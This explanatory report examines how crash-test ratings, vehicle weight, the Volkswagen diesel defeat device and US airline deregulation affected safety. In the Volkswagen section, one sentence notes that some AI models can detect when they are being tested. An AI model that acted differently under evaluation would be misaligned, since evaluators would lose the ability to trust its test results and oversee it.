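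Two surveys suggest that some buyers will act on a safety comparison they trust, and Ford had no such comparison to offer them in 1956. Each survey followed sales for about a week after a heavily publicised result, which is too little evidence for IIHS president Adrian Lund's conclusion that "safety sells" in *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013).

Evidence from visits to the IIHS website is similarly mixed. Brumbelow found in *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages* that traffic to almost all cars' rating pages rose in the week after a news release, including pages for cars not in the release. The size of the increase did not consistently depend on whether the car had done well. Cars that had lost IIHS's yearly safety award had 16 percent fewer views five weeks after the new awards. Volvo's pages had nearly three times as many views as its sales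 would predict, while those of GMC, a brand known for trucks, had 70 percent fewer than predicted. This suggests that people who look up ratings already care about safety, but the study could not track what visitors bought.

Carmakers may respond to ratings even if few buyers do. A rating can last as long as the design, and the S60's rating covered the 2011 to 2018 model years. Losing a few sales a month over that period could cost more than strengthening the car once. Carmakers told GAO that ratings had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star results. The share of rated cars with a good grade in IIHS's side test reached about 90 percent by the 2012 model year, nine years after the test began.

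### Did the ratings save lives?

In June 2026 Schumacher and colleagues estimated that improvements made in response to IIHS's front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They started by comparing deaths per registered vehicle in cars with a good grade and in cars with any lower grade. If the rate is 20 percent lower in the good cars, the effectiveness, *E*, is 0.2. They then calculated the lives saved in each year as

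*D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

where *D* is the number of deaths that year, *G* is the share of rated cars on the road with a good grade, and *G*₀ is that share when the test was new.

Suppose 1,000 people die in a year when 60 percent of cars are good, up from 10 percent at the start, and *E* is 0.2. If no cars had been good, there would have been 1,000 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) deaths, or about 1,136. If 10 percent had been good, there would have been 2 percent fewer, or about 1,114. By this formula, the test saved about 114 lives that year.

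The moderate overlap test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved in the IIHS estimate, and the side test for 18,224. The driver-side small overlap test adds about 3,600 and the roof test about 1,400. The researchers calculated the effect separately for people with and without seat belts, because people in cars with lower grades were less likely to wear them. Without this step, the estimate would have been 52,937.

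Federal rules were also making cars safer during these years, so IIHS tried to exclude their effect from its estimate. The researchers counted only cars with front airbags. From the 2008 model year, they counted only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA had issued the final versions of the relevant rules in 2007. These restrictions lowered the estimate by only about 4 percent before the adjustment for seat belts. They do not remove the effect of airbags improving over time. They may also remove some real benefits of the tests, because the tests probably encouraged carmakers to fit side airbags.

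A larger problem is that the formula keeps the share of good cars where it was when each test began, as though carmakers would have made no further progress on that kind of crash for up to 25 years without the tests. That is hard to believe, because they were also responding to government ratings, foreign rules and cheaper computer simulation. The IIHS researchers argue that the timing supports crediting their tests, since the government's frontal test had already influenced designs long before 1995. This makes the government's ratings a less likely explanation for the gains, but it doesn't justify assuming that carmakers would have made no progress without the IIHS tests.

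The estimate also doesn't adjust for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight. If careful drivers choose well-rated cars, the estimate attributes some of the effect of their driving to the cars. The small overlap results suggest this may have happened. An earlier IIHS study that adjusted for such differences found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The 2026 estimate uses 20 percent for belted occupants and 25 percent for unbelted ones, even though it compares good cars with all lower grades, which should produce a smaller gap. However, the small overlap test contributes little to the total, and the figures for side crashes fit the earlier research better.

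IIHS was assessing its own programme for its 30th anniversary, and the paper was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Its claim of a "nearly 900-fold" financial return deserves particular caution. The researchers valued the lives saved at $538 billion and divided this by the $600 million that insurers had contributed. They left out what carmakers spent to make cars stronger, which buyers presumably paid for.

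NHTSA researchers took a more cautious approach in a 2024 study that Schumacher and colleagues cite. They estimated that vehicle safety improvements from the previous half-century saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. They credited most of these lives to technologies linked to federal standards. They credited lives directly to ratings only for the first few years of the government's programme, because they could not separate the later effect of ratings from improvements they had already counted. The IIHS estimate averages about 1,860 lives a year, so even if it is right, ratings saved far fewer lives than seat belts and federal standards did.

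Comparisons of real crashes are a better test of whether the ratings predict drivers' survival. IIHS researchers found in 2005 that in head-on crashes between vehicles of the same type, the odds of death were 74 percent lower for the driver of a car rated good in the moderate overlap test than for the driver of one rated poor, with a wide uncertainty range of 28 to 91 percent. When they included other kinds of crashes, the difference was 34 percent, and the uncertainty range included no effect. For side crashes, a 2011 study found that drivers of cars rated good had a 70 percent lower risk of death than drivers of cars rated poor.

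Swedish researchers found a similar pattern for Euro NCAP. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared cars that had collided with each other. Those with three or four stars had about a 30 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury than those with two stars or no rating. A 2010 follow-up with Anders Kullgren found a 68 percent lower risk of death in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 points. The difference for injuries of all kinds was only about 10 percent. Tingvall later chaired Euro NCAP and Kullgren worked for an insurer, so this work is not fully independent either. But researchers in different countries found that better-rated cars protect people better, so it is very unlikely that the ratings saved no lives. IIHS's tests probably saved well under 48,352 lives, but still thousands.

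### Designing for the test

For its first five years, the small overlap test covered only the driver's side. In 2016, IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating, and some had structures that were visibly stronger on the driver's side. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017.

This is an obvious weakness of ratings, but it is also some of the best evidence that they work. Better steel or computer models would have helped both sides of the car, so general progress can't explain a difference between them. The untested side is a rough comparison group, which studies of competition and safety usually lack. The comparison shows that carmakers spent money to improve their scores, and that some were willing to leave the passenger worse protected when no score depended on it.

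The design of a test can also hide a danger from buyers. IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest grade in side tests, mainly because they had no side airbags. GAO found that NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars. NHTSA's test used a lower barrier, and its side ratings did not count head injuries. A carmaker that looked only at the government's ratings therefore had little reason to fit side airbags.

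A car designed for a particular test should at least do well in that kind of crash, but manipulating the test doesn't guarantee even that. In December 2023 an independent committee reported 174 irregularities in testing at Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota. They affected 64 models, including cars sold under other brands. In some side-impact tests, staff had used a timer to set off the airbags instead of relying on the car's sensors. Daihatsu suspended shipments of all its cars. Regulators later allowed most models back on sale after checking them.

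The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, which left staff under pressure to pass each test the first time. This is close to what the argument about competition and safety predicts, because a company that wanted to bring out cheap cars quickly left too little time for testing. Most of the affected tests were for legal approval, not consumer ratings, so the case shows that safety rules can fail under the same pressure. A tester that buys its cars from dealers and crashes them itself is much harder to deceive.

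### When nearly every car scores well

As cars improve, a crash-test rating can become saturated, meaning that nearly every car passes and the rating no longer distinguishes safer cars from less safe ones. In 2005, GAO found that this had happened in the US government's programme. The average frontal rating for drivers had reached 4.6 stars, and over 95 percent of the tests run in 2004 produced four or five. Buyers could see few differences between cars, and carmakers had little reason to improve further. Yet a four-star car with a 20 percent chance of serious injury was at least twice as dangerous in the frontal test as any five-star car, even though both ratings looked good in advertisements.

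NHTSA had also decided to raise the speed of its legally required frontal test from 30 to 35 mph, the same speed as the rating test, phasing this in for vehicles built from September 2007. The change made the rating less useful to buyers, but it required every carmaker to prove its cars safe at a speed that had once been a voluntary target.

IIHS ended its roof test in 2022 because virtually every vehicle was earning a good grade. Buyers could no longer learn much from the results. Schumacher and colleagues also write that federal roof rules had come close to requiring a good grade, although elsewhere in the paper they place the federal requirement in the marginal range.

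Testers have made their tests harder as more cars earned top ratings. In 2012, cars that did well in IIHS's moderate overlap test often failed its small overlap test. IIHS had introduced the small overlap test partly because such crashes accounted for nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats of well-rated cars. IIHS has since replaced its original side test with one that uses a heavier and faster barrier. Its new moderate overlap test also has a dummy in the back seat, where protection had improved less than in the front.

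At the start of 2026, Euro NCAP made the biggest change to its rating system since 2009. It now scores cars on four stages: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in a crash, and rescue afterwards. The new tests include checks on whether touchscreens distract drivers and whether electric door handles still work after an impact. According to La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé*, from 2028 a car will need at least 80 percent in every stage to earn five stars, and until then the thresholds for the first two stages are lower. Semana's *Carros más seguros* reports that Euro NCAP will revise its tests every three years.

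Several models have already met the new standard. The first two cars tested, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. *Euro NCAP 2026 crash test results have been published* (Alexandrova, 2026) lists three more five-star cars in September, all Chinese, and *Neuf SUV cinq étoiles à l'Euro NCAP* (Bouchaala, 2026) reports that nine SUVs earned five stars in November. These results suggest that many cars can earn top scores soon after a test gets harder. They do not mean that the new tests are already saturated, because carmakers knew the rules in advance and the thresholds will rise.

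The US government has moved more slowly. In late 2024 NHTSA announced that its ratings would cover four more driver-assistance features, including lane keeping and automatic braking for pedestrians, and a pass/fail test of how well a car's front protects pedestrians. It planned to start with the 2026 model year but postponed the changes by a year. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025), a group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its procedures for the pedestrian crash test. The complaint was reasonable, since carmakers need to know a test's procedure before they can design for it, but the delay left buyers with the older ratings for another year.

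In May 2026, a version of the Tesla Model Y became the first vehicle to pass the four new driver-assistance tests (CollisionWeek, *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests*, 2026). Pass/fail tests show buyers which cars meet a minimum, but they give carmakers no reason to improve after passing.

NHTSA has also used its rating tests as a reason to give carmakers more time. A federal rule requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, with a deadline of September 2029 for major manufacturers. In November 2026 the agency proposed extending that deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. If NHTSA adopts the extension, a carmaker with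 a better system before 2031 will have to rely on ratings and advertising to persuade buyers to pay for it.

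## People outside the car: vehicle weight, pedestrians and diesel exhaust

Crash-test ratings mostly measure how well a car protects the people inside it, often the buyer and the buyer's family. Cars also injure pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and their exhaust harms people who live nearby. A carmaker wins few extra sales by protecting these people. In the decades when ratings and laws made cars safer for occupants, US buyers moved to vehicles that were more dangerous to everyone else.

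### Weight as a contest between buyers

Suppose a 5,000-pound SUV and a 3,000-pound car collide head-on at 30 mph each and lock together. Momentum is conserved, so the wreck moves at 7.5 mph in the SUV's direction. The SUV's velocity changes by 22.5 mph and the car's by 37.5 mph. If they had weighed the same, each would have changed velocity by 30 mph. A larger change means more force on the people inside, so the SUV's extra weight moves some of the danger from its own occupants to the car's.

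A parent who buys a heavier vehicle to protect a child gives other parents a reason to do the same. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional crashes kill other people. For every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year.

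An earlier version, *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2002), explains the method. White used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 to compare how often people died when the other vehicle was a car and when it was something larger, allowing for speeding, seat belts, type of road and drivers' ages. White then calculated the effect of replacing all the larger vehicles with cars. For pickups and vans, the change would prevent 2.6 fatal crashes involving other people for each additional fatal crash involving the former occupants of those vehicles.

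For SUVs this ratio was only 0.44, which would mean they prevented more fatal crashes than they caused. But that result assumes 4.17 million crashes a year involving SUVs, while a footnote in the same paper puts the number at 580,000. With the lower number, the ratio is about 3.5. The SUV sample also included only 16 crashes in which an SUV occupant died. The evidence that large vehicles endanger others is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

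In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) measured the effect of vehicle weight, which White's data did not include. They found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death in the struck vehicle by 40 to 50 percent. If 10 in every 10,000 collisions with the lighter vehicle kill someone in the struck car, 14 or 15 would do so with the heavier one.

*Pounds that Kill*, a working paper by Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), used police reports from eight states, with vehicle identification numbers that revealed each model's weight. It covered only collisions that had happened, so the result can't come from heavy vehicles crashing more often. The result could still come from reckless drivers choosing heavy vehicles and having worse crashes. To check, the paper compared collisions between vehicles of equal weight. Collisions between heavier pairs were no more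 likely to be fatal, which suggests that drivers of heavy vehicles were not unusually dangerous. The estimate was also similar when the only difference in weight came from the number of people in the striking vehicle.

In ACCESS Magazine, the same economists describe added weight as a zero-sum game because it protects one driver about as much as it endangers another. They found that collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones. White had expected a fleet of only large vehicles to be safer than a fleet of cars. If the later finding is right, buyers who all choose vehicles 1,000 pounds heavier pay for more steel and fuel but are no safer from each other.

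Liability does little to discourage this. Drivers usually have to pay only if they were negligent, and White notes that courts apply the same standard of care to heavy vehicles as to light ones. Even when the driver is at fault, insurance covers only a small part of the loss. Anderson and Auffhammer report that 44 states required $25,000 or less of cover for each injured person, which was less than half of 1 percent of the $5.8 million at which the US Department of Transportation then valued a life. Manufacturers ordinarily pay nothing for the harm their vehicles' weight does to others.

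Large vehicles have since become less dangerous to people in cars. According to Claims Journal (2025), IIHS found that car occupants were once 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car, but only 20 percent more likely between 2017 and 2022. One reason is that carmakers agreed in 2003 to line up the stiff front parts of SUVs and pickups with those of cars, so that the larger vehicles would no longer ride over a car's crumple zone. Cars also gained side airbags and stronger sides, which IIHS's side test had encouraged.

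This improvement fits the pattern of the ratings, because people in the struck cars were also carmakers' customers, and a firm could sell them protection against other people's SUVs. The 2003 agreement went further by changing the vehicles that did the damage, but it required rivals to cooperate.

Extra weight also protects a vehicle's own occupants less than it used to. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports that above the fleet average, about 4,000 pounds in the study, more weight hardly reduces occupants' risk of death. Buyers of the heaviest pickups now put others at greater risk and gain almost no extra safety themselves.

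### Tall front ends and pedestrians

Weight matters much less when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, because even a small car vastly outweighs a person (Carrier Management, 2024). The height and shape of the front matter more. A low, sloping car usually hits an adult's legs, and the person rolls onto the hood. A tall front instead strikes above the pedestrian's centre of gravity (Monfort and Mueller, 2024, *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*). It hits the torso directly and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

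The largest IIHS study of this effect, *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024), covers 17,897 crashes in seven states, each between one passenger vehicle and one pedestrian. It measured front ends from photographs, counting hoods more than 40 inches high as tall and those 30 inches or less as low (IIHS, *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians*, 2023). Compared with low, sloped fronts, tall and blunt ones had a 43.6 percent higher risk of killing the pedestrian, and medium-height blunt ones had a 25.6 percent higher risk. Tall fronts also had a 45.4 percent higher risk even when they were sloped.

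Police reports contain little information about how fast a vehicle was going at impact, so drivers of tall vehicles may simply have hit people at higher speeds. Monfort and Mueller used a much smaller set of 202 crashes for which investigators had estimated the speed. The median pickup's front edge was 13 inches higher than the median car's, and this extra height raised the chance of a serious injury from 29 to 60 percent. The chance of death rose from 2.7 to 12 percent, but the sample was too small to rule out luck. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) controlled for the circumstances of each crash and found that an extra 10 centimetres of height raised the risk of death by 22 percent.

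### Why more pedestrians died

US pedestrian deaths fell to 4,109 in 2009, then rose to a peak in 2022. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, compares pedestrian deaths with all other road deaths.

| Year | Pedestrian deaths | All other road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,494 | 29,990 |
| 2019 | 6,272 | 30,083 |
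| 2021 | 7,470 | 35,760 |
| 2022 | 7,593 | 35,128 |
| 2024 | 7,080 | 32,174 |

From 2015 to 2024, pedestrian deaths rose 29 percent and all other traffic deaths rose 7 percent. Travel also grew, so a longer comparison per mile driven is more informative. Between 2009 and 2024, pedestrian deaths per mile rose about 55 percent, while all other deaths per mile fell about 3 percent. Those other deaths include motorcyclists and cyclists, so they are only a rough measure of how people inside cars fared. Nobody has good national figures on miles walked.

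Deaths in both groups have recently fallen. Pedestrian deaths appear to have fallen another 7 percent in 2025, to 6,732, according to preliminary state figures that use a slightly different count. California accounted for nearly half of that drop. Streetsblog California's *Pedestrian fatalities drop again but more needs to be done* (2026) says deaths inside cars are falling much faster than those outside. The federal figures show a smaller gap, with pedestrian deaths in 2024 down 7 percent from their peak and all others down 10 percent.

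Larger vehicles probably explain only part of the rise in pedestrian deaths since 2009. SUVs grew from 30 percent of registered passenger vehicles in 2010 to 57 percent in 2023, according to Monfort and Mueller, so the timing fits. But Tyndall estimates that limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres would save 509 pedestrians a year, about a sixth of the increase between 2009 and 2024. A lower limit would save more, but deaths have fallen since 2022 even though vehicles have not become smaller. Monfort and Mueller were surprised to find that a pedestrian's risk of death at a given speed was no higher than in US crashes from the 1990s. Better emergency care could have hidden some of the added danger from larger vehicles.

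Jackson and colleagues point to a rise in the share of pedestrian crashes that kill someone, from 4 percent in 2015 to 10.1 percent in 2024, and suggest vehicle size as one reason. The increase is too large for vehicle size alone to explain. Based on the IIHS estimate, the share would have risen from 4 percent to only about 6 percent even if every vehicle had changed from a low, sloped front to a tall, blunt one. Police may be recording fewer minor crashes, which would raise the share that are fatal. The federal sample behind these figures also replaced an older one in 2016, so the 2015 figure may not be comparable with later ones.

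Other dangers are severe but have changed too little to explain the increase. In 2024, 62 percent of pedestrian deaths happened where there was no sidewalk, a slightly smaller share than in 2015. Police linked about 8 percent to speeding, only slightly more than before. Drunk pedestrians make up a shrinking share of the deaths. More than three-quarters of deaths happen after dark, a share that rose a little until 2022. Recorded distraction has risen sharply among both drivers and pedestrians, but police have also become more thorough in reporting it.

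Smartphones also spread through Europe, yet pedestrian deaths in the European Union fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2018. Europe has different streets and speeds, so vehicles can't explain all of the contrast with the United States, but they may explain much of the difference in how badly crashes hurt people. Monfort and Mueller found that US pedestrians suffered injuries at lower speeds than German ones. The gap nearly vanished when they considered only US vehicles with fronts as low as a typical car's.

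### Adding pedestrians to the score

Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since its first results in 1997. A laboratory fires dummy heads at the hood and dummy legs at the bumper at 40 kilometres an hour. A hood with room to bend does less harm than one lying directly over the engine, so carmakers can improve their scores by changing the design.

At first, carmakers had little reason to protect pedestrians. Until 2009, Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection separately from occupant protection, with up to four stars. A carmaker could advertise five stars for occupants and ignore a poor pedestrian score, and many did. The first car with four pedestrian stars, the Citroën C6, appeared only in 2005. Its hood sprang up when the car hit someone.

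In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the results into one rating. Pedestrian protection made up 20 percent of the total, and a car needed a minimum pedestrian score to earn five stars. Pedestrian scores then improved quickly. The new rating was not the only cause, because European law had required pedestrian tests for new models since 2005 and was becoming stricter. But the slow progress before 2009 suggests that carmakers respond much more to a score for protecting people outside the car when it affects the overall rating that buyers look at.

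The redesigned cars seem to hurt people less. In 2011 Johan Strandroth and colleagues found that on Swedish roads with limits of up to 50 kilometres an hour, the risk of lasting injury was 17 percent lower for people hit by cars with medium pedestrian scores than for those hit by low-scoring cars. They found no clear benefit on faster roads. Claus Pastor of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute estimated in 2013 that raising a car's score from 5 to 22 points reduced the risk of death by 35 percent.

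Even so, the average hood height of new cars in Europe rose by about 7 centimetres between 2010 and 2024, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment. The tests rewarded softer hoods but did little to discourage high ones. IIHS (2023) criticised similar tests proposed for the US government's ratings because they would not measure how often a tall vehicle throws a pedestrian to the ground.

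NHTSA did not announce a pedestrian protection test for its ratings until late 2024, 27 years after Euro NCAP's first results, and then postponed the test. In September 2024 the agency also proposed a legal standard for protecting pedestrians' heads, which it expected to save 67 lives a year.

IIHS moved sooner with ratings for automatic braking. In 2019 it began testing whether cars brake for pedestrians, and it made a good result a condition for its safety awards. Its researchers later found that cars with the technology had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, but they found no benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS added a night test in 2022, and many cars that had done well in daylight did badly. It then counted the night result towards its awards. Automatic braking was easier to sell than a lower hood because drivers also want to avoid hitting someone, and the system doesn't make the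 vehicle look smaller.

### Volkswagen's diesels

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone that damage people's lungs and hearts. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as clean, but they met the legal limit only in the laboratory. Software in the engine controller checked for signs of an official test on rollers, such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. If it detected a test, the car cleaned its exhaust fully. On the road, the car switched to a setting that released far more nitrogen oxides. Engineers call such software a defeat device. Some AI models can likewise detect that someone is testing them.

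The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the difference by accident. It expected US diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to show European regulators what was possible. It paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three cars on real roads with portable equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the California regulator's laboratory.

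Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in late 2014. California tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Its chief executive resigned, the company pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and American and German courts sent former managers to prison. Volkswagen still sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, which some people cite as evidence that cutting corners pays.

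Volkswagen paid far more in the United States than the estimated damage to health there. Steven Barrett and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the excess pollution in the country would cause about 59 early deaths, at a social cost of roughly $450 million. The main US civil settlement in 2016 was worth up to $14.7 billion. About $10 billion of that was for buying back cars and compensating their owners, and $2.7 billion was for reducing pollution, but the people who had breathed the exhaust received no payment for it.

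A penalty this large should deter a firm that expects to be caught, but Volkswagen used the software for about six years before it was caught. Suppose cheating saves a firm $1 billion and being caught costs it $15 billion. The firm will expect to gain on average if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 1 in 15. Volkswagen had good reason to think the chance was low, because regulators tested cars only in the laboratory.

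Buyers had little reason to look for the deception, and they couldn't see or measure nitrogen oxides. Cleaning the exhaust fully would have used more fuel or, in some models, more cleaning fluid, and almost all the harm from not doing so fell on other people. Still, some buyers had paid extra for a clean car and felt cheated when they learned the truth. Rivals that obeyed the rules had more reason to complain, since they had to sell more expensive or less powerful diesels against Volkswagen's. Mazda repeatedly postponed its US diesel because it struggled to meet the limits with the performance it wanted.

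In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines had agreed to a US settlement worth about $1 billion over devices similar to Volkswagen's in 1.3 million engines. After 2015, road tests showed that many other European diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, though often because their makers had exploited loose rules. The European Union began requiring road tests with portable equipment for new models in September 2017, and diesels designed for those tests were much cleaner in ordinary driving.

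## US airlines after deregulation in 1978

The people most at risk in an airline crash are the passengers and crew, so an airline's customers have a stronger reason to care about its failures than Volkswagen buyers had to care about exhaust fumes. But passengers can't inspect an engine or test a pilot before they buy a ticket. In 1978 the US government let airlines compete much more freely, and economists have studied the results closely.

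### What the 1978 Act changed

Borenstein and Rose point out in *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?* that government policy did more than markets to shape airline service during the industry's first six decades. From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. McKenzie (1991) writes in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that the board had not admitted a new major airline for decades. Since airlines could not undercut each other, they competed with meals, films and frequent flights.

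The Airline Deregulation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in October 1978, phased out federal control of routes by the end of 1981 and of fares a year later. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated both, closed at the start of 1985. By then the number of airlines flying large jets had risen from 60 to 148, according to Moses and Savage (1990) in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. Bylow and Savage (1991) estimate in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities* that deregulation lowered inflation-adjusted fares by 8.6 percent.

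The Act left safety regulation unchanged. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified airlines, aircraft and pilots, set the rules for maintenance and training, and could ground an airline that broke them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, still investigated every civil aviation accident, a duty its chair described to the Senate (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Congress also stated in the Act that it intended no reduction in safety.

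FAA inspection weakened after deregulation. The agency had been losing staff since the early 1970s, and now it had to certify dozens of new airlines and recertify thousands of small operators. Moses and Savage cite a calculation that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. An FAA official admitted that routine checks on existing airlines "were mostly left undone". The agency began to rebuild its staff in 1984, and its audits led to large fines for well-known airlines. Investigators partly blamed poor FAA oversight for the crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington in 1982 and for several accidents at small airlines in 1985.

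### The accident record

Large US airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million departures in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, according to *Fear of Flying?*, a research review by Rose (1991). Researchers count accidents per departure because most accidents happen during take-off or landing. Other comparisons give smaller improvements, depending on the years and airlines they cover. Bylow and Savage report a 46 percent fall, from 6.5 to 3.5 accidents per million departures, and Moses and Savage report 36 percent.

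Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the fall in accident rates after 1978 does not by itself show that deregulation was harmless. Rose fitted a trend line to the accident rates of 1955 to 1977 and extended it. The rates after 1978 stayed close to the line, and she found no statistically significant change in the level or the slope. The rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the line, but four years were too few to distinguish a real slowdown in improvement from chance.

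The risk of dying on a flight fell more than the accident rate did. In 1989, Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated this risk for passengers on US domestic jets, separately for airlines that existed in 1978 and for 19 that entered the market later.

| Airlines | Years | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All jet airlines | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All jet airlines | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
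| Established airlines | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| New airlines | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

The new airlines look almost 14 times as dangerous as the established ones, but this figure depends on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. The other 16 new airlines had none. At the established airlines' accident rate, the new airlines would have had about 0.2 fatal accidents in total, so chance alone is unlikely to explain three. But with so few accidents, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 40.

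Most other measures show no such gap. In almost every study that Rose reviewed, new airlines had no more total accidents per departure than established ones, and in one their rate was less than half as high. The results also depend on which airlines count as new. Some studies include World Airways, which had flown charters for decades before it began scheduled service and then had two accidents on very few flights. But new airlines did have more accidents caused by pilot error, at 0.60 per million departures compared with 0.16 for the largest established airlines, possibly because their crews had less experience or training.

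If established airlines had skimped on maintenance after deregulation, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of their accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that this share fell between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent per departure, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54 percent. In a study of 42 jet engines, Mark Kennet found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. This suggests that airlines found some ways to save money without making flying more dangerous, though newer aircraft also needed less maintenance.

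### Low profits, small airlines and ValuJet

Even if the industry became safer, individual airlines may have taken more risks when money was short. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax) in the previous year. A crash can itself reduce an airline's profits, so using the previous year's margin makes it less likely that the comparison confuses cause and effect.

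Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with about 0.97 percent fewer accidents. An airline with a margin 7.6 points higher, a typical difference, would be expected to have 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was only marginally significant, but the link became stronger and more precise in comparisons of each airline with its own long-run average. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

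The smallest airlines in the study accounted for much of the effect. They had about 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to borrow more easily in bad years, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. Her data on less serious incidents show the same difference by size, but those data depend on what airlines chose to report.

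Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reports that later research mostly agrees. A study of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 found a similar link, which was again clearer at smaller airlines. In Canada, small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, but those whose debts exceeded their assets had worse records than solvent ones. Financial distress therefore seems to be a better warning sign than a low margin.

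These studies show that a lack of money can reduce safety, which is one step in the argument that competition reduces safety. But deregulation may not have reduced airlines' profits, so the studies do not show that it made flying less safe. McKenzie, who supported deregulation, argues that before deregulation airlines had already spent most of their potential profits on better service to attract passengers, and that open competition made them more efficient.

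Deregulation also changed which airlines served small towns. The Civil Aeronautics Board had made airlines subsidise short routes with profits from long ones. When this requirement ended, many large airlines left the short routes to commuter airlines with small propeller aircraft. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, while the largest jet airlines had 0.38. The commuter rate ranged from 0.67 at the 20 biggest commuter airlines to 4.08 at those outside the top 50.

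The 20 biggest commuter airlines mostly took over routes that jets had left, and flew them with fewer stops. Rose accounts for this by counting deaths per complete trip, which gives 0.87 per million trips on the large commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets. Passengers to small towns therefore probably faced about one and a half times the danger in the air that jet passengers did, rather than more than three times.

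Commuter airlines also provide some of the best evidence that safety rules work. In 1978 the FAA greatly tightened its requirements for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. Their death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because they had fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. In December 1995 the FAA announced that scheduled airlines using aircraft with ten or more seats would have to meet essentially the same standards as large jet airlines.

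Savage reports that the new airlines of the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, but those of the early 1990s were. The best known of the later group was ValuJet, which began flying in 1993 with two old DC-9 jets and had about 50 aircraft within three years. It kept fares low by buying used aircraft and paying contractors to do its heavy maintenance.

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators as cargo without the caps that stop them from firing, which makes them extremely hot. The NTSB blamed the contractor, ValuJet's failure to supervise it, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB had recommended such equipment after a fire on another airline's plane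 in 1988.

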